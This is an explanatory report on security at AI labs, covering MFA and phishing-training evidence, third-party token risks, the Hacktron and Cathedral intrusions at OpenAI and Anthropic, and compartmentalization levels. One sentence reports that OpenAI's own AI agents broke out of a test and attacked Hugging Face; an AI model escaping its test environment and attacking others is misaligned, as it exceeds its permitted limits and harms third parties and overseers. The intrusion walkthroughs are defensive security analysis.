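Companies that switch on MFA probably take other precautions as well, which may explain some of the difference. Meyer and colleagues partly addressed this problem with a second sample of 7,861 accounts with MFA, where someone had tried to get in with a leaked password. MFA stopped 98.6 per cent of these attacks. It failed about 1 per cent of the time with Microsoft's authenticator app and 1.66 per cent with text messages. Their breakdown does not include security keys. All six researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells both the accounts and the app, but the results are similar to Google's.

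A failure rate of 1.44 per cent is excellent for one person and less good for a company. Suppose an attacker has the passwords of 100 employees and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one gets him in is

1 − 0.9856^100 ≈ 77 per cent.

If every account can read the company-wide channels, he needs only one.

Both studies counted hijacked accounts, whatever the hijackers did with them, so neither shows how much research a lab would avoid losing. In Google's data, only 453 of some 351,000 attempts, or about one in 800, came from attackers who had picked their victims. A spammer who meets a second factor moves on to the next name on his list. Somebody who wants one lab's training recipe is more likely to try malware or a former employee next, and neither study would count that as a failure of MFA. MFA also doesn't stop an insider, who logs in with his own key.

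### Does phishing training work?

Many companies also try to teach staff to recognise phishing by sending them simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicks the link sees a page of advice.

The largest recent trial took place in 2023 at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees. The hospital had randomly assigned staff to five groups. Four groups saw different kinds of training page after a click, while the control group saw only an error message. Averaged over the ten emails used, about 14 per cent of the control group clicked, compared with about 12 per cent of the trained groups, a difference of 1.7 percentage points before rounding.

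The wording of the email mattered far more. Under 2 per cent of recipients clicked on a message about their Outlook password, while 31 per cent clicked on one about holiday policy. By the end of the study, 56 per cent of employees had clicked at least once. Staff who had just finished the required yearly security course did no better than those who had taken it many months before.

Phishing training makes little difference when an attacker needs only one click. If he emails 20 people, the chance that at least one clicks is about 95 per cent without training (1 − 0.86^20) and 92 per cent with it (1 − 0.88^20).

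The effect was small partly because few people read the advice. More than half the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24 per cent of them. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19 per cent less likely to fail later phishing tests, but they may already have been more careful. Ho and colleagues also cite an earlier 15-month trial with 14,000 corporate employees, in which trained staff did worse than untrained staff.

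Companies that sell training report much larger effects. KnowBe4's *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026) found that 33.2 per cent of employees fall for a simulated email before training and 4.2 per cent after a year of it. KnowBe4's press release (2026) called this a 79 per cent reduction, although the two figures give 87 per cent. The data cover 14.8 million users, but the company's summaries mention no untrained group for comparison. One simulated email can fool fifteen times as many people as another, so much of the fall could come from sending emails that were easier to spot later in the year. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a 52 per cent fall within six to eight months, but this is also a change over time, so the same doubt applies.

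Roger Grimes, who works for KnowBe4 and admits that he is biased, responded to the trial in *Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value?* (August 2025). He called studies of this kind limited and said that they never run training as his company recommends, with simulated phishing emails at least monthly. But UC San Diego Health sent them about once a month and used a yearly course designed by KnowBe4. Grimes also said that fewer than 3 per cent of KnowBe4's customers had ever had a data breach while they were customers, whereas four in ten companies have one each year. Firms that pay for training may be more careful in other ways, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the training.

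He is more persuasive when he says that some phishing will always get past technical defences, and that nobody abandons software updates just because they don't stop every attack. But a lab still has to weigh the benefit of training against the employee time it takes. Ho and colleagues think technical measures probably offer a better return, such as hardware keys and password managers that fill in a password only on the right site.

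Training may work better if it urges people to report suspicious emails. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 university staff. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for everyone else, and most of this gap came from lasting differences between people. On average, a click followed by the advice page made another click somewhat more likely, but this increase largely vanished when the page urged people to report suspicious emails. The study was observational, so it is weaker evidence than the hospital's trial, which did not measure reporting.

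One careless person can let an attacker in, but a single report is enough to alert the lab's security team. In the university's data, staff reported 5.6 per cent of the simulated phishing emails. At that rate, if an attacker writes to 50 people, the chance that at least one of them reports the email is 1 − 0.944^50 ≈ 94 per cent. The security team can then delete it from other inboxes and cancel the tokens of anyone who clicked, though a fast intruder may already have copied what he wanted.

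## Outside software connected to internal systems

Security keys protect staff logins, but labs also connect outside software to their chat, documents and code, and this software holds its own access tokens. An intruder who breaks into one of these programs can steal its tokens without sending any employee a fake login page. In 2026 two groups of security researchers got into frontier labs through outside software, at OpenAI in July and at Anthropic by early October.

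### How outside software gets its tokens

Suppose Ines's lab runs a public forum on another company's software. The forum offers single sign-on so that members don't need another password. When Ines clicks the sign-on button, the forum sends her browser to the lab's login server, which checks who she is and issues a token for the forum to keep.

A well-designed token specifies which user it represents, which service it is meant for, what it permits and when it expires. The forum needs little more than Ines's name, so its token should permit nothing else, and every other service should reject it. If the login server grants wider permissions, or another service doesn't check which service the token is meant for, anyone who controls the forum can act as Ines elsewhere.

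A sales tool usually gets its token through a consent screen. For example, an account manager wants the tool to announce new contracts in a chat channel, so he clicks "connect". The screen lists the permissions the tool's maker requests, perhaps to post messages and read channels, and he clicks "allow". The chat service then issues a token, which the maker stores on its own servers. The tool has to work at night, when nobody is there to touch a security key, so the token often lasts for months or renews itself. The token may keep working long after the sales team has stopped using the tool.

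Many companies let their personnel system open and close staff accounts automatically, because it has the earliest record of who has joined and who has left. An intruder who controls such a system may be able to open an account for himself.

AI assistants are the newest kind of software to hold these tokens. A connector lets an assistant read or change things in another service, such as email or a code repository. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, has a GitHub app that requires access to repositories and automated workflows by default, according to *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise*, by the security firm BeyondTrust. When a company authorises the app, this access includes the company's private code. BeyondTrust found a way to steal the app's token, and OpenAI has since fixed the flaw. SiliconANGLE (2026) noted that a thief could have used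 the token to move around a company's repositories wherever Codex had broad permissions.

Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) reported that the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built around the protocol. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security made public, but many of those it reported privately were still unfixed. Alt Security did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems.

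### As weak as the weakest service

A lab's core systems are only as secure as the least protected service whose tokens they accept. If the chat service accepts a forum's tokens, an intruder who breaks into the forum can use them to get into the chat, however well the lab guards the chat.

This rule is slightly optimistic, because an attacker can try every service and needs only one to fail. Suppose the core systems accept tokens from 40 outside services, each of which has a 2 per cent chance of a serious break-in this year. If the break-ins are independent, the chance of at least one is

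1 − 0.98^40 ≈ 55 per cent.

If each of 40 connected services has a 2 per cent chance of being broken into, the chance that at least one is broken into is 55 per cent (1 − 0.98^40). Halving the risk at every vendor would lower this to 33 per cent (1 − 0.99^40), and cutting the number of services to ten would lower it to 18 per cent (1 − 0.98^10). The 2 per cent is a guess, and break-ins aren't independent, since many vendors build on the same components. But cutting services is easier for a lab than reducing vendors' risk, because it can disconnect a service whenever it likes and has little influence over how vendors write their software.

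### From a public forum to OpenAI's code

OpenAI's community forum runs on software from Discourse, and members can sign in with their OpenAI accounts. The tokens that Hacktron's researchers stole from the forum in July 2026 also worked on ChatGPT, and at least one belonged to an employee who had connected Codex to OpenAI's private code on GitHub.

The researchers never had to attack the code repository, because GitHub received requests from an app that OpenAI had approved, on behalf of an employee who was allowed to read the code. Each connection had an ordinary purpose, but a token for a discussion forum mistakenly also gave access to a work tool.

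Hacktron gives this timeline for 25 July, in UTC:

- **05:00–06:00:** The researchers gain control of the forum's server.
- **08:00–10:00:** They report the problem through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws.
- **13:30–15:30:** They enter an employee's account and have his or her Codex propose a harmless change to the main repository. Then they stop.
- **22:49:** OpenAI confirms that it has fixed the flaw on its side.

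The confirmation came about 14 hours after the first report, which is quick, especially on a Saturday. But that was about 17 hours after the break-in, and a criminal would not have sent a report. Hacktron's wider project sent thousands of test images to several companies, and the researchers knew of only one, Shopify, that had noticed them.

OpenAI said that it had "narrowed the permissions on Community sign-in tokens" and revoked the affected tokens and sessions, according to the Wall Street Journal article in Mint. This mattered more than repairing the forum software because, as Hacktron points out, a break-in at any other service using OpenAI's sign-on would have given the same access. Discourse says it repaired the forum software on 25 July, and Hacktron says the repair was made by the following Monday. A topic on OpenAI's forum from that Monday announces that the forum "is back", so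 it had probably been offline over the weekend.

The researchers could have used ChatGPT to read files in the repository, which holds much of OpenAI's research code. Hacktron says it avoided opening any internal code and proposed the change only to prove it had access. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of code changes and of metadata (information about the repository rather than its contents). Both statements could be true if Codex had to look at part of the repository to prepare the proposal. However, they cover only what these three people did. As with the 2023 breach, someone else may have got in earlier unnoticed.

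OpenAI specified that Hacktron's reward was for the flaw on OpenAI's side, because the programme explicitly excluded testing of the forum. The exclusion is arguably reasonable, since the forum is on another company's servers and OpenAI may have no right to invite strangers to attack them. But it also meant that researchers who followed the rules would not have tested the service that led to the code.

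OpenAI later moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. Its president, Greg Brockman, said they found and fixed "a number of serious issues". Hacktron's intrusion was one reason for the move. Another was that earlier in July, OpenAI's own AI agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company.

### Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic

Cathedral is a cybersecurity start-up founded in 2026 by former staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a US cost-cutting body. In early October, it told Anthropic it had got into the company's internal systems. The Washington Post made this public later that month, after its journalists saw a draft of Cathedral's report.

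Cathedral was testing Anthropic under the company's bug bounty programme. According to UA.News' *Cathedral accessed Anthropic data in under 12 hours*, the researchers spent several days trying to get into Anthropic's own software before moving on to business tools made by other companies. AI agents found a way into those tools within 12 hours. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic and many other companies use the tools for sales and administration, and that Cathedral withheld the tools' names for security reasons.

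Cathedral said its agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages about Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners, as well as basic account records. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

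These accounts can be reconciled. Anthropic's list of what Cathedral did not reach omits research discussions on Slack, and in the statements quoted by the press, Anthropic does not dispute that Cathedral read some. Those messages could be more useful to a thief who wants algorithmic insights than everything else Cathedral found. They might contain settings like the ones Ines pasted into her team's channel, or only arguments about a release date. NDTV, carrying the Reuters article, describes them as discussions of "sensitive model details", which suggests they included settings, but that description comes from Cathedral's side.

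The 12-hour figure excludes the days of failed attempts, so it understates how long the whole operation took. It is still a fair estimate of the time needed by an attacker who goes straight to the outside software, as the next one may well do. The failed attempts are also mild evidence that Anthropic's own software is secure, although a few days is a short test.

Anthropic said that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it shut off access the same day, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. Infobae, an Argentine news site, objects that there was still time to read salaries and transcripts. This seems right, since an intruder can copy a short message about a training method in the first minute.

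Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the consequences for national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. This does not answer the complaint about disclosure, because researchers can access little data and still not report everything they did. Full disclosure is useful because a company that does not know everywhere an intruder went cannot be sure that it has closed every route.

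An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration said that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. According to TechRadar, the phrase hardly fits Cathedral, which works on cyber operations for the US military and government. The official's conclusion is still plausible, since a leading intelligence service has more people and money than a start-up.

Both companies had a financial interest in how the story was told. Cathedral sells cybersecurity, so a frightening report is good advertising. Inc. Russia reports that three federal agencies had recently signed contracts with Cathedral and that investors value it at $1.4 billion. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi* reports that the news broke only hours after Anthropic had filed for the sale. In November,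 Anthropic listed at a valuation of about $2 trillion. The official was not neutral either, because the administration works with Cathedral on simulated AI attacks.

Alex Stamos, head of security at the AI company Cognition and probably the best source available, reviewed the findings at the Post's request and considered them serious. He said that connecting outside apps was a problem for the whole industry, but that Anthropic could have done better with its vendors.

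Anthropic found no sign that anyone else had exploited the flaws. It switched off the affected services until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed the problem. Darin Fredde of the security company Ridge Security told TechRadar that the real test would be independent verification that the routes were closed. At the end of November, Anthropic said it had fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). That number reflects a good deal of effort but is a poor measure of safety, because a single overlooked connection can matter more than thousands of minor faults.

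### When a vendor has many customers

Criminals have used the same weakness on a much larger scale. In August 2025 attackers used tokens stolen from Drift, a sales-chat product owned by Salesloft, to copy records from its customers' Salesforce databases. Google's threat researchers counted more than 700 potentially affected organisations, including several security companies. The customers had all given Drift a token, so the attackers did not have to get past each customer's login. They also searched the copied records for passwords and keys to other systems. The thefts began around 8 August, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on 20 August.

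Sometimes a vendor has access to the model itself. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of companies access to Mythos, a model that can find software vulnerabilities. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic was looking into unauthorised access through a vendor's environment. According to SC Media, a handful of people located the model by combining a breach at a vendor with knowledge of how Anthropic composes its web addresses. Anthropic said that the intrusion did not spread from the vendor's environment to its own systems. If so, the separation between the two companies protected Anthropic's systems but not the model, which was available on the vendor's side.

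### Which controls would have stopped these intrusions

A lab cannot rewrite a vendor's software, but it can limit what the vendor's token can access. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs was therefore too pessimistic when he told TechRadar that "security maturity is capped by the weakest vendor you integrate with" and that no amount of in-house engineering changes this.

**Narrow permissions** would have stopped Hacktron at the forum. With a token that revealed only a member's name, the researchers could have embarrassed OpenAI by defacing its forum, but they could not have entered ChatGPT. ChatGPT could also have refused any token meant for the forum, and a lab should use both protections in case one fails. At Anthropic, narrow permissions would probably have reduced the damage, because a sales tool that can post in one channel but read none is little help in stealing research. A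 firmer conclusion would require knowing which tools Cathedral used and what they were allowed to do.

Vendors often ask for more access than they need, and a tool may stop working properly if the lab refuses. A coding assistant, for example, is useless if it cannot read the code. But GitHub lets a company restrict an app to chosen repositories, so a lab can at least keep the app away from its most sensitive code.

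**Separate identity systems** for public and internal services would also have stopped Hacktron. An employee would have one account for the forum and another, on a different login server, for work, so a token from the forum would not work on internal services. This separation is harder for OpenAI than for most companies because its staff use its own product for work. Codex was available to the public and connected to internal code, and the same sign-on served both uses. Separation would not have helped Anthropic much, because sales and personnel tools are internal services.

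**An inventory of connected apps** lists every outside program that holds a token, who approved it, what it can read and when it was last used. A lab can then remove the connections that nobody needs. OpenAI already knew it had a forum, so an inventory would have helped only if it had also recorded which services accepted the forum's tokens. In *The Defender's Window*, Brockman says that OpenAI now uses AI models to search continuously for accounts with too many privileges and for "unintentional trust boundaries". Such a search should find tokens like the forum's. At Anthropic, an inventory might have revealed a path from business software to Slack, but someone would still have had to close it.

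**Vendor review** means checking a supplier's security before connecting its software and at intervals afterwards. It would probably have missed the flaw in OpenAI's Discourse forum. Hacktron had examined Discourse before and did not consider it an easy target. The flaw was in a third-party component that Discourse used, and the component's developers had fixed it the previous year without marking the change as a security fix. Review might have helped more at Anthropic, where Stamos saw a gap in the company's dealings with vendors. It would be most useful for agreeing terms in advance, such as how quickly a vendor must fix a reported flaw and whether outside researchers may test the connection.

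**Fast revocation** lets a lab cancel all of a vendor's tokens at once. It limits the damage from a break-in but cannot prevent one, and it only begins when somebody notices the break-in. In 14 hours at one megabyte per second, an intruder could copy 50 gigabytes, or ten million documents the size of Ines's. Revoking the tokens within minutes of an alert would greatly reduce the amount copied, and the lab could automate this for the clearest warning signs.

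A false alarm then leaves the sales team without its tools until someone checks. If the alarm is real, the tools may be unavailable for longer, as they were at Anthropic while the company waited for its vendors. A lab that has practised working without a tool will be quicker to switch it off.

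## Limiting who can read internal chat and documents

Hacktron's and Cathedral's researchers got in through outside software, and what they could read then depended on the permissions of the accounts and tools they had taken over. A lab cannot prevent every intrusion, but it can reduce what each account can access.

### Why chat leaks so much

People use workplace chat to spread information quickly, and it is usually set up for that. In many companies, any employee can open most channels without asking. A team channel may have a dozen active members, but if it is open to all staff at a lab of 3,000, 3,000 accounts can read it.

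An intruder who takes over an accountant's login probably doesn't know about Ines or her channel, but he can search for "training recipe" and get every matching message that the accountant could open. With AI search, he doesn't even need to guess the right words. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, the engineer charged over the hidden recorder at OpenAI, used an AI tool meant for employees to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. According to the Reuters article in NDTV, he also used it to find out which of them were likely to meet Saudi ministers. A tool of this kind can find research just as easily if its user has access to that research.

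Old messages stay available unless the lab limits how long it keeps them. An intruder who can read three years of messages gets about 36 times as much as he would if the lab deleted them after 30 days. Much of the older material will be worthless, but he can pick out what is useful.

Copies of messages also leave the chat service. An administrator may export the whole archive for the company's lawyers, and the channel permissions do not apply to the exported file. Contractors and partners often join channels as guests, sometimes from laptops that the lab does not manage. Meeting software also creates written records of conversations that used to go unrecorded. At Anthropic, Cathedral's agents accessed both meeting transcripts and Slack messages.

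Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company used to keep much of its research documentation on Slack and GitHub, and that some employees feared a determined attacker could find crucial information there. OpenAI replied that it had restricted access to sensitive work, and one of the five agreed.

Faults in the surrounding software can still expose restricted channels. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reported that independent researchers had recently found bugs that let them view OpenAI employees' internal communications. The researchers said the company disregarded them at first.

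Jacob Coxon also complained about Slack when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, but he was not talking about security. He had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his main charge, that the labs were taking reckless risks with everyone's lives. He called it an arrogant gamble to enter the "endgame" of the race to build superhuman AI, and thought that nobody should launch such a thing from a private company's Slack. The translations in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* and Dalmacija Danas' *Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz* give this statement the same meaning.

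Coxon objected that a private company was making decisions that affect everyone, and locking more of the company's channels would not change that. Infobae confused this objection with a security problem when it later wrote that Cathedral's intrusion had proved Coxon right.

### How the risk grows with the number of readers

Let p be the chance that a given reader's account is the source of a leak in a given year, whether through an intruder or through the reader's own actions. If a channel has n readers and their risks are independent, the calculation is the same as for connected services, and the chance of at least one leak is

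1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose p is 0.1 per cent, which is only a guess. Then

- 3,000 readers give 1 − 0.999^3000 ≈ 95 per cent
- 30 readers give 1 − 0.999^30 ≈ 3 per cent.

A lab can lower the risk of a leak by improving logins, which reduces p, the chance of a leak through any one person with access, or by restricting the channel, which reduces n, the number of people with access. If 3,000 people have access, the lab would have to cut p from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000 to get the risk down to 3 per cent. Removing 2,970 people who never read the channel would achieve the same result and is much easier.

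The readers' risks are not really independent, though. Some attacks expose every reader at once, such as a break-in at the chat company. If that has a 2 per cent chance of happening in a year, the risk for a channel with 30 readers rises to

1 − 0.98 × 0.999^30 ≈ 4.9 per cent.

Cutting the channel to ten readers would lower this to 3.0 per cent, and no further cut could bring it below 2 per cent. A lab with very small channels should therefore spend its next hour of security work on the chat service itself.

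Readers' risks can also rise and fall together. Suppose nobody leaks in half of all years, while in the other half a new browser flaw raises everyone's risk to 0.2 per cent. The average is still 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one leak among 3,000 readers falls to about 50 per cent, because half the years are safe. The chance among 30 readers stays at about 3 per cent. The formula therefore exaggerates the danger of large channels when risks are strongly linked, though the small channel is still far safer.

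An attacker who knows which 30 people work on a secret project will concentrate on them. If this raises each person's chance of being the source of a leak tenfold, from 0.1 to 1 per cent, the chance that their channel leaks is 1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26 per cent. This is a good reason to hide the membership list as well as the messages.

The largest error probably comes from miscounting n, the number of readers. Administrators, connected apps and AI assistants can often read a channel without appearing as ordinary members. If one of the 30 members pastes the key message into an all-staff channel, n goes back up to 3,000.

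### Settings that limit reading and copying

Restricting channel membership is the most direct control because it reduces the number of people who can read a channel. At ISL2, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want restricted sharing to be the default, so that people have to justify wider access rather than secrecy. But memberships tend to accumulate because people change teams and nobody removes them from their old channels. Brockman lists "forgotten permissions" among the old gaps that AI models now make easier to find. Having memberships lapse after three months unless somebody renews them would solve most of this problem, though it would annoy some people.

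**Sensitivity labels** specify how people and software should treat a document. If Ines marks her design document "highly restricted", the file system can block her from copying it to a personal cloud account. But she has to choose the right label, and the label is usually lost when she copies two paragraphs into a chat message. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would have the operating system automatically tag any file made from a labelled one and block the new file from unapproved destinations too.

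**Expiry** removes old material automatically. A chat service can delete messages after a set period. For documents, a lab can give out encrypted copies and destroy the key on a set date, after which nobody can open them. Neither method affects photographs or retyped text. Deletion also removes useful research records, such as the record of Ines's thirty failed runs, which saves her own colleagues from repeating them. A sensible lab would move such results to a restricted archive before deleting the chat.

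**Export limits** prevent printing, screenshots and copying to unmanaged apps. They stop careless employees and slow malware, but a person can still photograph the screen with a phone. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore add a ban on outside devices in sensitive research areas at ISL4.

With **end-to-end encryption**, only the chat members' own devices can decrypt messages, whereas in ordinary workplace chat the provider's servers can read them too. Someone who breaks into the provider therefore gets scrambled text. A stolen login token is also much less useful without the keys. Malware on a member's laptop can still read the messages, because the laptop decrypts them for display.

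Encrypting messages so that the servers can't read them also causes problems for the lab. The servers can't search the archive, so each device has to keep and index its own copy, which may put years of research discussion on every member's laptop. The security team can't scan for pasted passwords or check later what an insider sent. Encryption adds little protection to a channel with 3,000 members, because malware on any one member's laptop can expose the messages. It makes more sense for a channel of ten people with little history to search.

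In autumn 2026, OpenAI's security team suspected three safety researchers of leaking details of model designs to an outside researcher. The team examined their phones and found that some had set their messages to the outside researcher to disappear on Signal, an end-to-end encrypted app, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Disappearing messages are a common privacy setting, so using them is poor evidence of guilt, but they leave investigators with no record to show whether the sender leaked anything. At ISL4, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues would forbid staff to share insights through any mobile messaging app, encrypted or not.

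**Watermarks and fingerprints** help a lab find the source of a leak. A visible watermark prints the reader's name across the page. A fingerprint gives each reader a copy with small differences in wording or spacing. Four choices between two wordings or spacings make 2^4 = 16 versions, enough for Ines's dozen reviewers, and twelve make 4,096, enough for every employee. Anyone who rewrites the document in their own words removes both kinds of mark.

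A "canary trap" is harder to remove because the copies differ in content. One reader's copy might give a slightly wrong training setting, an error that would survive paraphrase. The error could also mislead an honest colleague who uses the setting, so the lab has to limit such traps to details that nobody should be copying. Both methods work only if the leaked version appears somewhere the lab can see it, and a rival who quietly uses the recipe will not publish it.

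**Access logs** record who opened what and when. They don't prevent theft, but they let a lab work out afterwards what an intruder read. They are more useful when few people have access. If 3,000 people may open a document, an unexpected reader is hard to recognise, but if only 30 may open it, any other name in the log is worth investigating.

### Compartments, from custom to separate buildings

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider compartments the central principle for protecting insights, and the specialists they consulted strongly agreed. They show how compartments work by following Dr Chen's question about another team's training recipe through the levels.

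| Level | How Dr Chen gets her answer | What an intruder in her team's systems can read |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | A colleague pastes the full recipe into a shared Slack channel | The full recipe |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's lead, who sends a summary | Her team's material and the summary |
| ISL3 | A cleared researcher writes a summary without the techniques or settings, and software logs the transfer | The same, but unusual requests trigger an alert |
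| ISL4 | Two members of the other team approve the transfer, and the summary carries a mark unique to her | The same, but the lab can trace a leaked copy |
| ISL5 | Administrators pass on her request without seeing technical content, and staff carry the answer across on a removable drive | The same, with no network path to the other team |

**At ISL2**, access depends entirely on managers' judgement. This arrangement takes little effort and already prevents an intruder with Dr Chen's login from browsing the other team's repository. But a team lead in a hurry may send the whole document because that is quicker than writing a summary.

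At **ISL3**, access depends on an approved list of members for each compartment rather than on custom. The login system enforces the list across every connected service, so removing a name takes effect in all of them. Each compartment also has a codeword that reveals nothing about its content. In the example, the training team's is ALPINE and the data team's is SUMMIT. Members sign a confidentiality agreement for each compartment they enter. The first transfer from ALPINE to SUMMIT raises an alert, as would a series of requests from one person to several compartments.

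These lists are only as reliable as the software that checks them. An administrator, or an intruder with an administrator's account, may be able to bypass these checks and open the files directly.

**At ISL4** each compartment has its own encryption keys and, where feasible, its own key management system. Someone who controls every SUMMIT server cannot decrypt ALPINE's files. When Dr Chen's summary moves from ALPINE to SUMMIT, a hardened transfer machine decrypts it with ALPINE's key and encrypts it again with SUMMIT's. Separate keys don't stop an insider in ALPINE from stealing its files, because that person is authorized to read them.

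**ISL5** separates the staff of the most sensitive compartments. Each person works in only one compartment, in an isolated building, and waits through a cooling-off period before transferring to another. Dr Chen doesn't know who works on ALPINE. A foreign intelligence service that recruits her can learn about SUMMIT, but would have to start again to reach ALPINE.

Compartments reduce the size of a leak more than its likelihood. Suppose a lab divides 3,000 staff and all its secrets equally among 100 compartments of 30 people, and each person has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking in a year. The chance that at least one compartment leaks that year is still 95 per cent. But each compartment has only a 3 per cent chance of leaking, so the lab loses about 3 per cent of its secrets on average. If every employee could read everything, the lab would have a 95 per cent chance of losing all its secrets.

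That calculation treats all secrets as equally valuable. If a lab's best idea fits on one page, the lab cannot divide it, and an attacker would have reason to put their full effort into the compartment that holds it. Dividing works better for a long training recipe, because a thief needs several parts before any of them is much use. Executives are another weak point because they hear about every project. A recorder in their conference room could capture secrets from many compartments in one afternoon.

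Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not prescribe where to draw the boundaries. A lab might separate new model designs from data processing, research prototypes from production systems, or general improvements from techniques specific to dangerous abilities. At ISL4, independent assessors try to cross each boundary. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a broader exercise of this kind, in which researchers from Cathedral would use OpenAI's models to challenge its defences, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*.

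### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI had adopted a form of compartmentalization by July 2025, when the Financial Times described its "information tenting" policy. Gülen (2025) explains in *OpenAI thinks it’s being watched* that the policy restricts which employees can access sensitive algorithms and new products. He gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, which the company limited to designated staff during development. McKay notes in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* that the policy also restricts who can discuss a project in shared office space.

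The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had installed fingerprint scanners, put proprietary technology on computers with no internet connection, and begun to require approval for outside connections. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) also mentions stricter vetting of staff, and Futurism mentions stronger physical security at data centres and a larger cybersecurity team. On RAND's scale, project lists and vetting are ISL3 measures, while fingerprint scanners and offline computers first appear at ISL4. OpenAI therefore seems to have chosen measures from different levels instead of completing one level at a time.

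SiliconANGLE reports that the tightening accelerated after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025. OpenAI alleged that DeepSeek had used distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Tenting does not prevent distillation, because an outsider can collect the answers by using the product. DeepSeek's release was also not the original reason for tenting, since OpenAI had already released o1 in late 2024. OpenAI may have concluded from the episode that rivals badly wanted its methods.

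It is hard to tell how well the tents have worked. The Reuters sources were still worried about wide access to information in November 2026, but some of what they described was in the past. A tent also protects a secret only for a while. Once o1 was on sale, only the details of how to build such a model were still worth hiding.

### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

US intelligence agencies have used named lists and codewords for decades, and they have still suffered enormous leaks from people with legitimate access.

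In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a classified network that many thousands of people could use. The State Department responded by disconnecting its cable database from that network, which reduced the number of people with access to the cables (n in the formula).

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a system administrator working under contract for the National Security Agency, took files that he had no need to read but could reach because of his technical role. The agency's director said afterwards that it would cut the number of administrators by about 90 per cent, and the agency began to require two people for some administrative tasks. A lab that relies on ISL3 lists has the same weakness, because its administrators can reach files they have no need to read. This is the best argument for separate encryption keys.

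Jack Teixeira, who maintained computer systems for the Air National Guard, posted classified documents in online chat groups in 2022 and 2023. Air Force investigators found that colleagues had noticed him reading intelligence he did not need, and that some superiors had failed to report it properly.

These cases show three ways in which compartments fail, though they can't show how many other leaks compartments prevented. The leaks also came after the government had deliberately loosened compartments by pushing the agencies to share more. It did so after investigators of the attacks of 11 September 2001 criticised the agencies for keeping information from one another that might have helped to uncover the plot. Manning's access was partly a result of that policy.

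### What secrecy costs a lab

The equivalent failure at a lab would be less dramatic than the one before 2001. Another team might spend three weeks rediscovering Ines's method, or repeat her thirty failed runs, because nobody on it could read her channel. AI research also came out of universities, where scientists discuss unfinished work openly. According to the Reuters article in NDTV, OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep some of that culture, partly because it attracts staff and partly because open discussion can lead to breakthroughs. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders in such a tense competition "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

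Whether he is right depends on how much the lab would sacrifice. If compartments slowed its research by 5 per cent, it would lose about 18 days a year. That would be worthwhile if they kept a competitor from stealing a technique worth eight months of progress, but not if the competitor was going to discover the technique within two weeks anyway. A lab could reasonably put a few long-lived secrets in strict compartments and leave everything else at ISL2.

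The specialists consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues disagreed sharply over whether strong security was worth the delay to research for a particular organisation. Both sides accepted that the threat was real and that the delay would be considerable. Research slows most at ISL5, where staff are allowed to work in only one area, because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several.

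Compartments can also shut out the people who check whether a model is safe. Safety researchers look for signs of trouble in the reasoning that current models write out. A new design might make a model more capable but its reasoning harder to follow, and a researcher who cannot see the design may not find out in time to object.

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI suspected of leaking, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, had raised this concern inside the company. OpenAI dismissed them on 1 October 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI confirma la salida de tres trabajadores* (2026). Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces a statement in which the company said that they had violated clear policies on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for speaking out.

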